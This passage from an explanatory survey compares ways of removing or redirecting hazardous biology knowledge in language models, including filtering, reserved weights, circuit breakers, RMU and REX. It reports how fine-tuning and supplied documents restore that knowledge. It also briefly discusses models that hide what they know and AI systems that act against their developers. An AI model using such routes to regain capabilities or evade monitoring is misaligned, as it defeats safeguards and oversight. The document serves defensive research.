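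All the comparisons favour filtering, but the advantage depends heavily on how the developer filters and how the tester retrains. Filtering precisely seems to matter a great deal. When Rathi and Radford hid single tokens, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they discarded whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The gap widened with model size under both methods.

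### Setting weights aside for deletion

A filter fails wherever it misses something. Labelling billions of documents accurately is expensive, and dangerous passages often appear inside harmless documents. Shilov and colleagues therefore let the model learn everything but confine the unwanted knowledge to weights that they can later delete. In the Wikipedia model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Training treats each text according to its label:

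- If the text is about biology, it can change only the reserved weights.
- If the text is certainly about something else, the model has to predict it with the reserved weights switched off.
- If nobody is sure, training proceeds as normal.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method tolerates missing labels because unlabelled text about biology still mostly activates, and therefore mostly changes, the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the other weights.

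In the Wikipedia model, relearning biology took 92 million tokens of biology text. A model trained with a strict filter, which also withheld medicine, chemistry and environmental science, needed the same amount, and an RMU model needed 13 million. Confining the knowledge slowed ordinary learning by 5–6%, which may explain some of the resistance to relearning, since a model with weaker general knowledge has more to catch up on. Shilov and colleagues measured loss because their models were too small for WMDP.

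*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each MLP block for every sensitive subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. The developer can switch each subject on or off after a single training run, whereas filtering requires training a new model for every combination of subjects.

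Roland and colleagues express what a model has learned as the fraction of normal training that would give the same loss. When only half the data was labeled, models with 800 million parameters scored 0.85 on the withheld subjects after filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. At this size, much of even the 0.60 reflects general skill with language rather than remaining knowledge of those subjects. They do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

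### Damage to related knowledge

The claim that removal harms useful knowledge is weaker when removal is done by filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 45.7% on MMLU, and their weakly filtered one scored 44.7%. Rathi and Radford's filtered models lost a little knowledge of biology along with medicine, but had no noticeable losses in other subjects. Redirection also damages knowledge of neighbouring subjects, as RMU did with virology and computer security.

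Supporters of redirection can point to subjects in which useful and harmful skills are almost the same. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without weakening defensive security. A developer can't expect a model to fix software flaws if its training data leaves them out. Redirection can depend on the request as well as the subject, so in principle a model could use the same facts to help with defence and decline to help with an attack. No method has come close to doing this reliably, and Roland and colleagues suspect that clean separation may be impossible when capabilities overlap this much.

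### Inferring a missing fact or reading it in the prompt

Models can learn a surprising amount from very little text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from documents that were in English apart from the odd French phrase. So even a small amount of text that slips past a filter can matter, but learning from that text is different from working out a fact that appeared nowhere. It is still unknown whether dangerous abilities emerge from data that a filter has correctly approved. More capable models should be better at such inferences, but the largest filtered models in these studies had only 6.9 billion parameters.

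The evidence about facts supplied in the prompt is much better. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the abstract. When the prompt contained the abstract, the filtered models answered well, but it was harder to get correct answers from them once the researchers had added circuit breakers. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness as filtering.

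Circuit breakers presumably help because they disturb the model's representations of the subject, which arise whether the facts come from the weights or from the prompt. This result is the best evidence for redirection over removal, but it may not extend to every kind of redirection, since O'Brien and colleagues did not run the test with RMU or LUNAR.

One objection is that a person who can give the model a dangerous document already has the document. O'Brien and colleagues make this point, and their test supports it, because a non-expert with the abstract could answer the questions unaided. But AI agents now search for material on their own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a model trained without a dangerous capability may regain it through online search. An agent that finds, compares and explains a hundred papers would help a non-expert far more than one abstract does,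 but the test did not measure that kind of help.

This protection also restricts legitimate users, since a biosecurity team could not use such a model to summarise a paper on pathogens. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest making use of the weakness of filtering. The provider could run a model that lacks the dangerous facts and connect it to a database of them only when it serves trusted users.

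None of the defenses tested withstood retraining combined with a supplied abstract. Filtered models failed with or without circuit breakers. Redirection's advantage over removal therefore holds mainly against people who can prompt a model but can't change its weights.

### Why some researchers insist on absence

Other researchers argue that a strong claim of safety requires the harmful knowledge to be absent from the model's weights. Someone may develop a better way to extract hidden knowledge after a model is in use, but no method can recover a fact from weights that contain no information about it.

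Supporters of removal also argue that it is practical to test whether knowledge is absent. The split test retrains a model to answer, so it should expose even a model that deliberately hides what it knows. They worry about AI systems that act against their developers as well as malicious users. Such a system might find a way to use knowledge that a developer had only redirected. If the knowledge were missing, the system would have to work it out again, and people monitoring its written reasoning would have a chance to notice. They accept that this protection would not last against a vastly more capable system, which could rediscover much more.

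Developers could cite the absence of harmful knowledge in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who hold that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that it lacks a harmful capability. Le and colleagues' experiments count against relying on resistance alone, because their rerouted models kept the capability yet largely resisted fine-tuning. Filtering also gives developers a record of what went into the model, which they can use as evidence. The record is imperfect because filters miss some documents, but it doesn't depend on anyone having thought of the right attack.

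Harmful knowledge that is absent from a model can also be trained back in. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many, and that someone able to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect obtaining good training material to be harder. The WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material may be much harder to assemble. An organisation with money and experts might still manage it, so leaving the knowledge out of an open model mostly protects against people who have neither.

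Some harms require no particular knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined a smaller model whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text. It resisted retraining only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart, and it was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. Circuit breakers worked on both models. The researchers suspect that filtering works well for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but does little to reduce a tendency to comply or to be abusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

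### Combining the two

Filtering and redirection have different weaknesses, so they work well together. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, models with both filtering and circuit breakers resisted misleading examples and direct changes to their representations better than models with filtering alone, and did about as well on the other tests.

A filtered model also needs something to control its answers on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford's models often replied to medical questions with repetitive nonsense or confident falsehoods, and one listed cancer among the possible causes of dry lips. But a simple classifier could still use the models' representations to separate medical tokens from others, almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model, so redirection could probably still act on those representations.

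Rathi and Radford used ordinary refusal training instead, with mixed results. The model trained without the medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### What each approach costs when the model already exists

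Filtering adds little expense only if the developer was already going to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training required. But training each model took about 15,600 hours of processor time, even though the models were small and deliberately undertrained, and a $476,000 contract covered all the training runs.

| Approach | What the developer must do | Reported cost |
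|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Train a new model | About 15,600 processor-hours for 6.9 billion parameters |
| Reserved weights | Train a new model with some labelled data | 5–6% more than ordinary training |
| Circuit breakers | Train adapters on the existing model | 20 minutes on one processor for 8 billion parameters |
| LUNAR | Train one matrix in the existing model | With an adapter, 1/64 of the values that adapters across all MLP blocks of a 32-layer model would need, by the formula from Shen and colleagues |

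By these figures, training a new model takes tens of thousands of times as much processor time as adding circuit breakers, though the processors and models differed. The gap matters most when a developer learns only after training that a subject is dangerous, because the developer can redirect the existing model within a day but can't use filtering until training the next one.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, offer a compromise for models that already exist. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many MLP blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. It has four steps:

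1. Find the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does, and add copies of them to the model.
2. Train only the copies on hazardous text. Train only the original experts on general text, with the copies switched off, so that the hazardous knowledge in the originals fades.
3. During this training, teach the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep general text away from them.
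4. Delete the copies, then use a light round of RMU to suppress what remains.

REX thus removes most of the knowledge and redirects the rest. On the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 points and changed its MMLU score by less than 3 points. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX and from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU, close to the original model's 83.2%.

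That comparison applies better to a developer's own fine-tuning than to an outsider's. In the REX procedure, the developer reattaches the copies before fine-tuning, so that the copies can absorb hazardous knowledge again, and deletes them before release. Someone who downloads the public version has no copies to attach, so their fine-tuning could restore more of that knowledge. The method also needs a mixture-of-experts model, a collection of hazardous text and substantial further training, so it takes much more work than redirecting a single layer, though far less than retraining from scratch.
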